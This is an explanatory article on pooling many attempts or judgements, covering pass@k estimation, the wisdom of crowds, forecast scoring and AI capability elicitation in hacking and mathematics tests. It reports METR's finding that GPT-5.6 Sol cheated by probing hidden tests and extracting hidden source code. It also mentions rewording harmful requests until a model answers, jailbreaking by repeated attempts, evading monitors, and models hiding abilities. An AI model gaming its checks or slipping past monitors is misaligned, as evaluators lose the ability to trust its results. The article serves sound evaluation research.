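# Pooling independent attempts and judgements to measure hidden abilities and catastrophic risks

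## Why many attempts or judgements can beat one

Pooling means taking many attempts at a task, or many answers to a question, and drawing one conclusion from the whole set. People who test AI systems and people who estimate the risk of disasters both use it, because a single attempt or answer is a poor guide to what they want to measure.

Suppose a tester asks an AI model to break into a practice computer, and the model fails. The model may lack the skill, but it may also have made a mistake that it would avoid on most other tries, or its harness (the prompts, tools and software that let a model act on a task) may have lacked something it needed. Latent ability is what a system or person could do under the best conditions, and one failure is weak evidence of its limits.

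Some events, such as a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen, have happened rarely or never, so a risk analyst has no long record from which to estimate their probability and asks a specialist instead. The specialist's estimate may be off by a factor of ten, and the analyst can't tell from the estimate alone whether it is too high or too low, or by how much.

Both fields call their remedy "elicitation", but the word means something different in each. Capability elicitation means getting the best performance a system can give on a task, through better prompts, better tools or more tries. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting numerical judgements, usually probabilities, from specialists. A tester can keep rewriting a prompt until the model succeeds, because the aim is to find out what the model can do. But an interviewer who keeps rewording a question until the specialist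 names a higher probability makes the answer unreliable.

### Keeping the best and combining all

Pooling attempts means keeping the best result. If ten locksmiths try to open a safe and only one succeeds, that one success shows the safe can be opened. The method needs only a reliable way to recognise success. For a safe, the open door is enough. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), a security competition, solving a challenge yields a secret string that proves the solution.

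Now suppose the ten locksmiths guess how much money is in the safe before it is opened. One guess will be nearest, but nobody can tell which, so pooling combines them all. This helps only if the errors differ, so that guesses that are too high offset those that are too low.

The two operations can give very different results. Suppose eleven people each have a 40% chance of solving a puzzle, independently of one another. If anyone can check a solution, the group succeeds when at least one person does, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.6¹¹, or 99.6%. (AI researchers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.) If the eleven instead vote on a yes-or-no question that each independently answers correctly 40% of the time, and nobody can check the answer, the majority is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them.

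Pooling results the wrong way can understate an ability or overstate a risk. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a reader who sees only the 1% success rate may conclude that it cannot do the task. The highest probability given by a panel of specialists is just the highest guess, and a larger panel will usually produce a higher one.

### Galton's ox

Both operations were applied to the same set of answers from a cattle show at Plymouth in 1906. Visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card and wrote on it their guess of what a live ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The organisers kept the best answers by comparing them with the true weight and giving prizes for the closest. The statistician Francis Galton then borrowed the cards and combined the guesses.

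In *Vox Populi* (1907), Francis Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and sorted the other 787 by the weight guessed. He took the median, the middle guess, as the voice of the people, reasoning that a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He reported a median of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%.

Those figures contain mistakes. Kenneth Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and found that the ox weighed 1,197 lb and the median guess was 1,208 lb, an error of 11 lb. The mean guess, which Galton gave only in a later letter after a reader had asked about it, was 1,197 lb, correct to the nearest pound. Only one of the 787 competitors did as well. The individual guesses were much less accurate, with a quarter at or below 1,162 lb and another quarter at or above 1,236 lb.

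This is a single contest, and it is famous partly because the crowd's estimate was so accurate. The mean and the median of the same guesses differed by 11 lb, and Galton could not have known before the weighing which would be closer. It is also unclear how expert the crowd was. Galton thought that many competitors knew little about cattle, but Perry-Coste (1907) took the opposite view in a reply titled *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*. Galton answered that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some guesses were too wild, but he admitted that he had no facts to test this. The contest is therefore poor evidence that a crowd of amateurs would do as well.

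### Condorcet's jury theorem

For yes-or-no questions, a much older result gives conditions under which a majority vote is more likely to be right than any single voter. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published it in 1785. The modern form, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that voters are right or wrong independently of one another and that each has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The probability that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

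Let each voter be right 60% of the time. One voter alone is right with probability 0.6. With three voters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. Together that makes 64.8%. With eleven voters, at least six must be right:

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{11-k}\approx 0.753$$

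Adding ten voters has raised the chance of a correct majority from 60% to 75%, but this gain depends on each voter being right more often than not and on voters making their errors independently. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the chance of a correct majority is 35.2% with three voters and 24.7% with eleven, so the group gets less reliable as it grows. Independence is also hard to secure. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but voters who have all heard the same lying witness will still tend to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the claim that huge groups are almost certain to be right as untenable, and regards the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable as the better account of crowd wisdom.

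### Why the average beats a guess picked at random

For numerical answers there is an exact result that needs neither independence nor competence. Call the answers s₁ to sₙ, their average c, and the truth θ. Each person's error splits into two parts, the distance from the average and the average's own error:

$$s_i-\theta=(s_i-c)+(c-\theta)$$

Square both sides and take the mean over all n people. The squaring produces a cross term, 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ), but distances from an average always add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes. Rearranging what remains gives

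$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-c)^2$$

The squared error of a group's average answer equals the average squared error of the individual answers minus the variance of those answers. Scott Page, of the University of Michigan, calls this the Diversity Prediction Theorem. Since variance is never negative, the squared error of the average answer is never larger than the average squared error of the individual answers.

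Suppose three people guess the number of coins in a jar that holds 60. They say 50, 59 and 77, and their average is 62. Their squared errors are 100, 1 and 289, with a mean of 130. The squared distances of their guesses from 62 are 144, 9 and 225, with a mean of 126. The difference between the two means is 4, which is the squared error of the average. Under the identity, the average's squared error is no larger than the expected squared error of a member picked at random, but the best member can still be closer than the average, as the person who said 59 was here.

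Disagreement doesn't by itself make an average more accurate. If the third person had said 137, the variance would have been much larger, but the average would have missed by 22, because a wild guess adds to the average squared error as well as to the variance. Averaging removes the part of the error on which people differ but leaves the part they share, so guesses that agree closely can still have an inaccurate average. Guesses of 74, 77 and 80 have a mean squared error of 295 and a variance of only 6. The remaining 289 is the squared error of the average, which is 17 coins too high because all three people guessed too high by similar amounts.

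The ox is an extreme case. Wallis quotes a standard deviation of 61.9 lb, which the statistician Karl Pearson worked out from all the guesses, so the variance was about 3,831. With the mean exactly right, the average squared error was also about 3,831, and subtraction leaves nothing. (Page's own sum for the ox, 2,956.0 − 2,955.4 = 0.6, matches the nineteen percentiles in Galton's table instead of the full set of cards.)

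Part of the result also holds for other measures of error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains that the average has a lower expected error than an estimate picked at random under any strictly convex measure, roughly one in which each further step away from the truth adds more error than the last. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the same kind of decomposition to many of the error measures used for ensembles, which are groups of machine-learning models whose outputs are combined.

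### Calibration and the Brier score

Weighing an ox shows whether a guess at its weight was wrong, but a probability is harder to check. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been good. The usual test therefore uses many forecasts to measure calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For a well-calibrated forecaster, events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

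The Brier score is a common measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In its usual modern form, it is the mean of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.

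Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something they did not believe, and his score has this property. Someone who believes the chance of an event is q and states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this expression in p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is smallest when the forecaster states q.

The identity for averages applies to the Brier score because the score is a squared error. Suppose three judges give an event probabilities of 10%, 20% and 60%, and the event doesn't happen. Their penalties are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, with a mean of about 0.137. Their average forecast, 30%, has a penalty of 0.09.

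Good calibration alone is little evidence of skill. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, rain fell on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the rainy occasions from the dry ones. That forecaster would score 0.42 on Brier's original scale, worse than the 0.19 scored by the actual, varied forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, call a forecaster who always states the long-run pattern "climatological". Such forecasts lack sharpness, which is how concentrated forecasts are. For a yes-or-no event, sharper forecasts give probabilities nearer to 0 or 1. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

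### Why catastrophes resist the test

Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and catastrophes provide very few. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of some disaster at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 1,000, and fifty years pass without the disaster. If the yearly chances are independent, the probability of fifty years without it was 61% under the first estimate and 95% under the second. The two estimates differ tenfold, but the evidence favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.6.

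In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the point with two imaginary forecasters. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk, some enormously. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make roughly a trillion forecasts for the better one to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score.

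That figure depends heavily on the forecasters answering separate sets of questions, because luck in which questions each one gets then outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation on the same assumptions gives a total of around a hundred thousand questions, about a thousand of them on events rarer than 1 in 100. That is far fewer, but still too many for catastrophes, because no one has a thousand settled questions about them.

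Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions can make up for the lack of a test on catastrophes. If someone with a good record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would be no reason to believe them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) are far more hopeful about forecasting, but they concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the standard forecasting tournament is a poor fit, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Pooling forecasts doesn't solve this problem by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most forecasters of a catastrophe may share the same biases. Averaging doesn't remove a shared bias, and there is no run of outcomes to reveal it.

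## How repeated attempts reveal an ability

To find out whether an AI model can break into a practice network, a tester can run the same task repeatedly and soon see whether each attempt succeeded. An analyst estimating the risk of a catastrophe doesn't have this advantage.

Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent. As with the eleven people and the puzzle, k attempts come to nothing only if every one of them fails, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

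$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A skill that appears in 1% of attempts has an even chance of appearing at least once in 69 independent attempts, and a 95% chance in 299. If the success rate is zero, the skill will never appear, however many attempts are made. A tester who has seen only failures can't tell whether the rate is zero or just very small.

### Estimating pass@k

The tester doesn't know p, only that c of n attempts succeeded. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p seems natural, but the answer comes out too low on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the answer by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator without this bias:

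$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of different groups of k attempts that can be chosen from the n attempts, and the numerator is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The estimate is therefore the share of groups that include at least one success.

Chen and colleagues used it on Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote short Python programs. They generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems and tested every program. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

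In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it.

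A tester who saw only one of those ten attempts, picked at random, would have missed the ability 70% of the time. With five attempts the picture changes. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. (Putting 0.3 straight into the first formula gives 83%.)

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, though. If three succeed, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, which puts pass@5 anywhere from 29% to more than 99%. The estimator also gives odd results when k is close to n. Any eight of the ten attempts must include a success, because only seven failed, so the estimate of pass@8 is 100%, whereas a true success rate of 30% would give 94%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the two differ because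 the estimator averages over groups drawn from past attempts, not over sets of k new attempts.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the estimator requires each attempt to be an independent draw from the model and n to be reasonably large compared with k. The paper criticises the misuse of n to mean the number of test cases run on a single program, which counts as one attempt however many tests are run.

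### When tasks differ in difficulty

Testers usually report one success rate for a whole set of tasks, but this average is a poor guide to how many tasks repeated attempts would solve. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on each task in one half of the set and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 30%. If it succeeded 30% of the time on every task, ten attempts at each would solve about 97% of them. This model would instead solve almost all of the first half and none of the second, which is about 50% of the set.

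The flattening curve causes this error too, but in the opposite direction. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives the general result that putting the average success rate into the formula overestimates the true average of pass@k over the tasks whenever their success rates differ and k is above one, and is exact otherwise. Estimating pass@k for each task separately and then averaging avoids the error.

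Differences in difficulty also determine how fast the number of solved tasks grows. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system then available solved 43%. On programming-contest problems, the coverage of a much smaller model, Gemma-2B, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

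Brown and colleagues found that many of these curves roughly follow a power law, in which the negative logarithm of coverage shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. When coverage is high, that logarithm is close to the share of problems still unsolved. The power law is odd because, on any single problem, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same factor with each attempt. That decline is exponential, which is much faster. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential pattern on each of the 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts they checked.

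They traced the power law to the hardest tasks. Imagine a large set of tasks whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share still unsolved after k attempts is

$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

That leaves 9.1% of tasks unsolved after ten attempts, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. If every task had p = 0.5 instead, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved, and a hundred would leave almost none. In the mixed set, the easy tasks tend to be solved first, so the remaining ones are increasingly hard.

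Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version. If the density of tasks with success rate p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ as p approaches zero, the unsolved share falls like k⁻ᵇ, and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. The theory also explains an exception. When researchers tried to trick Llama 3 8B into answering harmful prompts, the share of prompts that had not yet worked fell faster than any power law. Every prompt worked within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the decline.

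A forecast of what thousands of attempts would achieve therefore depends on tasks that have produced few successes or none. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticized the common practice of fitting a straight line on logarithmic scales, because the estimates for different k reuse the same attempts and differ in precision, and a trend at small k may not continue at larger k. They instead fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the tasks' success rates, and used more of the attempts on the hardest tasks. With 10,000 attempts in total, they forecast the results of 10,000 attempts per task more accurately than earlier methods did.

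They assume that every task has a success rate above zero, so their forecast approaches 100% as k grows, even when the system can't solve some tasks. Some tasks can be too hard for a system even with many attempts. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, no model in the Pythia family solved any programming-contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

### A test on unsolved mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and many are still open. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, turned 68 conjectures from this collection into a test. The rules in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) require a model to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

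Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved any of the 68 conjectures, and it resolved 2. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, which resolved 5 across all of them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that reaching those five cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

Some conjectures were much harder for GPT-6 Astra than others. It resolved one in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others, with two to five attempts on each. Overall, 14 of the 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every conjecture had shared that success rate, the same attempts would have resolved about 13 conjectures instead of five.

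The rise from 2 to 5 can't be attributed to repetition alone, because the extra attempts also had larger budgets and varied set-ups. Every successful attempt on the three additional conjectures cost more than $300. One of these successes came in the official run. Epoch had metered GPT-6 Astra at the prices of an older, cheaper model, so that disproof cost $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it. Repeating the test under the original limit might therefore have kept producing the same two solutions.

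The 172 failures are weak evidence that those 56 conjectures are out of reach for AI, because they come from one model with particular tools and budgets. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

The fixed list of conjectures also makes it possible to count failures. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that people announce AI successes in mathematics but keep quiet about failures. An announced proof shows that a system succeeded once, but nobody can estimate how often it succeeds without knowing the number of attempts.

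### What a different harness adds

Repeating an attempt helps only if p is above zero, and p depends on the whole set-up, including the model, the harness and the budget. AISI found that no model finished its network attack exercise, "The Last Ones", with fewer than 30 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A hundred attempts capped at 10 million tokens would presumably all have failed, and a tester could have mistaken those failures for strong evidence that the model lacked the skill. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens.

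A harness can block success just as completely. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, questions that it could answer only by finding two documents in turn. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, and in 128 attempts the model never reached the document with the answer. An improved harness searched for the name from the first document, and the model reached the right document in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

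Most of the gains were less dramatic. On LawBench, a set of 100 tasks that ask for the charges in legal cases, a better harness raised the single-attempt success rate of GPT-OSS-20B by 25 percentage points. After 64 attempts per task the advantage was only 3 points, because the original harness had caught up. Kim and colleagues call the first kind of improvement elicitation, meaning more frequent success on tasks already within reach, and reserve the word expansion for tasks that become solvable. (Elsewhere, capability elicitation covers both.)

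The LawBench results also show why a tester might keep using the old harness. With 64 attempts per task, the original harness solved 53 tasks and the improved one solved 56. They had 49 solved tasks in common, so together they solved 60. A tester who switched completely to the improved harness would have missed four tasks that the original solved.

Variety can matter more than average quality when only the best attempt counts. Chen and colleagues saw this when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. Higher temperatures made the attempts differ more, and extra failures did not lower the score as long as one program worked. The research group Palisade has looked for variety among people instead, by inviting outside teams to enter their own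 AI agents in hacking contests.

Even a large pool of attempts and harnesses leaves some of a model's latent ability untested. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that pass@k does not predict or limit what the same model could do after further training. Pass@k also cannot reveal an ability that a model deliberately hides on every attempt.

### False successes

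Keeping the best result also keeps the errors of whatever decides which result is best. Suppose a checker accepts every real success but wrongly accepts a fraction f of failures. It then rejects an attempt only if the attempt fails and the checker notices, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The probability that it accepts at least one of k attempts is

$$1-\big[(1-p)(1-f)\big]^k$$

If a model can't do the task at all (p = 0) and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of failures, the probability of at least one apparent success in 100 attempts is 63%.

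When a model can do the task but rarely does, most accepted answers may still be wrong. The share of accepted attempts that are real successes is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

If an attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1% and a failed attempt is wrongly accepted with probability f = 1%, only about 9% of accepted answers are real successes. More attempts don't improve this share, because real and false successes accumulate in the same ratio. A tester has to examine the accepted answers more closely, and one confirmed success is enough to show the ability.

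Both formulas assume that the checker errs independently on each attempt. But a test suite with a gap can accept the same wrong program every time, so f may be zero on one task and high on the next. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) notes that coding and reasoning tasks often have only imperfect checkers, such as software tests or a language model judge.

Without a reliable checker, a correct answer may go unrecognised among the wrong ones. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a set of mathematics problems and raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they picked a final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4%.

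Formal proofs are among the safest cases. Epoch AI's checker accepts a Lean proof only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture and introduces no new assumptions, and it repeats every step of the check where the model cannot interfere. Epoch concedes Lean itself surely contains bugs, but expects false acceptances to be extremely rare.

Software tasks are harder to protect, partly because a model may attack the checker. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR classed an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden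 source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same kind of harness.

The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
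| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

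### Ability and reliability

A high pass@k shows that a model can do a task at least occasionally. To measure whether it succeeds every time, researchers use the probability that all k attempts succeed, usually written passᵏ. For independent attempts this equals pᵏ, and *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates it from c successes in n attempts as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 71%, and the chance that all three do is under 1%.

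Small samples can mislead here too. For an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, *AgentWorld* calculates a 2.2% chance of satisfying eight users in a row. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The estimator is right on average over many evaluations, but ten trials provide very little information about runs of eight.

Current systems score much higher when they need to succeed only once than when they must succeed every time. On the software tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), models' scores fell by a factor of two to three when they had to succeed in all three trials instead of at least one. Of 48 analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times.

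The ability to finish a long task even once depends on reliability at each step. If all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" were equally hard and independent, a model would need to complete each one about 96.3% of the time to finish in 30% of attempts. Raising that figure to 98.4% would double the finishing rate to 60%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes a similar result from May 2026, when a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The calculation is only a rough guide because the real steps differ in difficulty, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden new ability.

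The right measure for a given risk depends largely on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a thousand times unnoticed, and needs only one working attack. The same is true of someone who keeps rewording a harmful request until a model answers it, unless the provider intervenes. For these risks, the relevant measure is pass@k, where k is the number of attempts the person can make.

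An attack on a defended network is different, because a failure may raise the alarm. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt alerts the defenders and ends the attack. An attacker who otherwise keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}$$

When each attempt has a 30% chance of success (p = 30%), an attacker is certain to succeed eventually if failures never raise the alarm. If half of them do, the chance of success falls to 46%, and with p = 1% it is only 2%. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alert. The result therefore shows that the model can attack weakly defended systems, but AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

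Reliability matters most where a single failure can cause harm, such as when a hospital or a power company relies on a model to run equipment. It also matters for safeguards. If a monitoring system has an independent 99% chance of catching each harmful request, someone who makes a hundred of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

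## Contests and bounties for security researchers

The team that tests a model usually builds the harness too, so the team's blind spots can make the model look weaker than it is. Contests and bounties offer outsiders prizes or fees to try other harnesses. Much of the argument for them is based on two hacking tests in which a later team scored far higher than the first.

### Two low scores that later teams raised

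Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) included tests of whether language models could exploit flaws in small programs. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to write an input too long for the memory reserved for it, so that the excess overwrote a neighbouring value. The top score was 5%. In the "advanced memory corruption" tests, the model had to make a program crash, and the top score was 24%. Meta concluded that models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

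The models received a program's source code and had to reply with a single string, without writing out any reasoning or running the program. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, considered this unrealistic because human researchers form a guess, test it and correct it. Their harness, Project Naptime, let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, with up to 16 steps per attempt. The harness checked answers automatically, so a model could make 20 attempts and keep any that worked. The top scores rose to 100% and 76%.

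GPT-4 Turbo's scores separate the effect of the harness from the effect of repetition:

| Test | Harness | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Original prompt | 2% | 12% | 20% |
| Buffer overflow | Naptime | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Memory corruption | Original prompt | 32% | 40% | 42% |
| Memory corruption | Naptime | 36% | 69% | 76% |
| Memory corruption, corrected | Original prompt | 26% | 32% | 32% |
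| Memory corruption, corrected | Naptime | 32% | 51% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, the harness mattered far more than the number of attempts. Twenty attempts with the original prompt reached only 20%, and every solution counted in that figure was partial and earned half marks.

The rise from 24% to 76% on memory corruption overstates what Naptime added. GPT-4 Turbo scored 16% in Meta's paper. When Glazunov and Brand added a standard tool that detects crashes more consistently, its score with the original prompt doubled to 32%. They also noticed that some test programs contained an unintended crash that was much easier to trigger. After they removed it (the "corrected" rows), Naptime's score after 20 attempts fell from 76% to 55%.

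One sentence in the prompt could make a large difference. The original prompt did not include the fact that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, improved its buffer overflow score after 20 attempts from 26% to 72%.

*InterCode* (2023) introduced the other test, InterCode-CTF, which has 100 challenges from a practice site for high-school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in an early trial. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade, which later ran the hacking contests, reported that their agent solved 81 of 85 challenges (95%) with up to five attempts at each. They had worked on their harness for about five weeks. A version that used only GPT-4o solved 79 challenges (92%).

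The jump from 40% to 92% reflects a better harness, a newer model, more attempts and a shorter list of challenges. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 challenges, mostly because these needed web pages no longer available. A fairer comparison keeps the model and the remaining 85 challenges fixed. With a harness like the original, GPT-4o solved 26 challenges in one attempt each and 43 in ten attempts. With the improved harness, it solved 79 in five attempts.

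Several improvements to the harness contributed to this gain. When Turtayev and colleagues undid them one at a time, their best agent solved between three and eight fewer challenges. They also suspected that the models had seen some of the secret strings, or flags, during training. An agent told to submit flags without solving anything still got nine right, although seven of those challenges were probably simple enough to solve in a step or two. Memorised flags are unlikely to account for most of the improvement, because GPT-4o had the same training when it used the weaker harness.

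### Palisade's two contests

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) treat these revisions as a reason to stop relying on a single team. In March 2025 Palisade opened two hacking contests to AI agents, which faced the same challenges as human teams.

Palisade invited nine startups that specialised in AI hacking, three researchers and two leading AI companies. One researcher and one AI company accepted, but none of the startups did. Three individuals and a startup also asked to take part without being invited.

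Palisade held the first contest, AI vs. Humans, on 14–16 March with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges, with a prize pool of $7,500. All the challenges involved cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does), and teams could solve them on their own computers. Palisade chose the difficulty so that React&Plan, its agent from the InterCode-CTF work, would solve about half. Teams were ranked by how many challenges they solved, and ties went to the faster team.

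Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger annual competition, ran from 21 to 26 March. About two-thirds of its 62 challenges required an agent to interact with an external machine. Only two AI teams entered, with four agents between them, three of which were Palisade's.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans: solved (of 20) | AI vs. Humans: rank | Cyber Apocalypse: solved (of 62) | Cyber Apocalypse: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
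| CAI | 19 | 20 | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade Claude Code | 19 | 21 | 5 | 2,496 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 | – | – |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 | – | – |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 | – | – |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 | – | – |
| Palisade React&Plan | 14 | 66 | 2 | 3,199 |
| Palisade Aider | – | – | 3 | 2,953 |

Petrov and Volkov describe CAI's 20th place in the first contest as both "top 5%" and "top 13%". The first percentage is out of all 403 registered teams, and the second is out of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI placed 859th, which is in the top 10.6% of the 8,129 registered teams, or the top 21.5% of the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge.

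Petrov and Volkov's claim that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans in Cyber Apocalypse therefore depends on counting thousands of teams that solved nothing, some of which may never have opened a challenge. Counting only teams that solved at least one challenge better shows how the agents compared with people who made a real attempt. Rank in the first contest also depended heavily on speed. Every team from 20th to 33rd place had solved 19 challenges, so their order was decided by time alone.

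Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon for hacking of about an hour of a median participant's time, counted from opening the challenge to submitting the flag.

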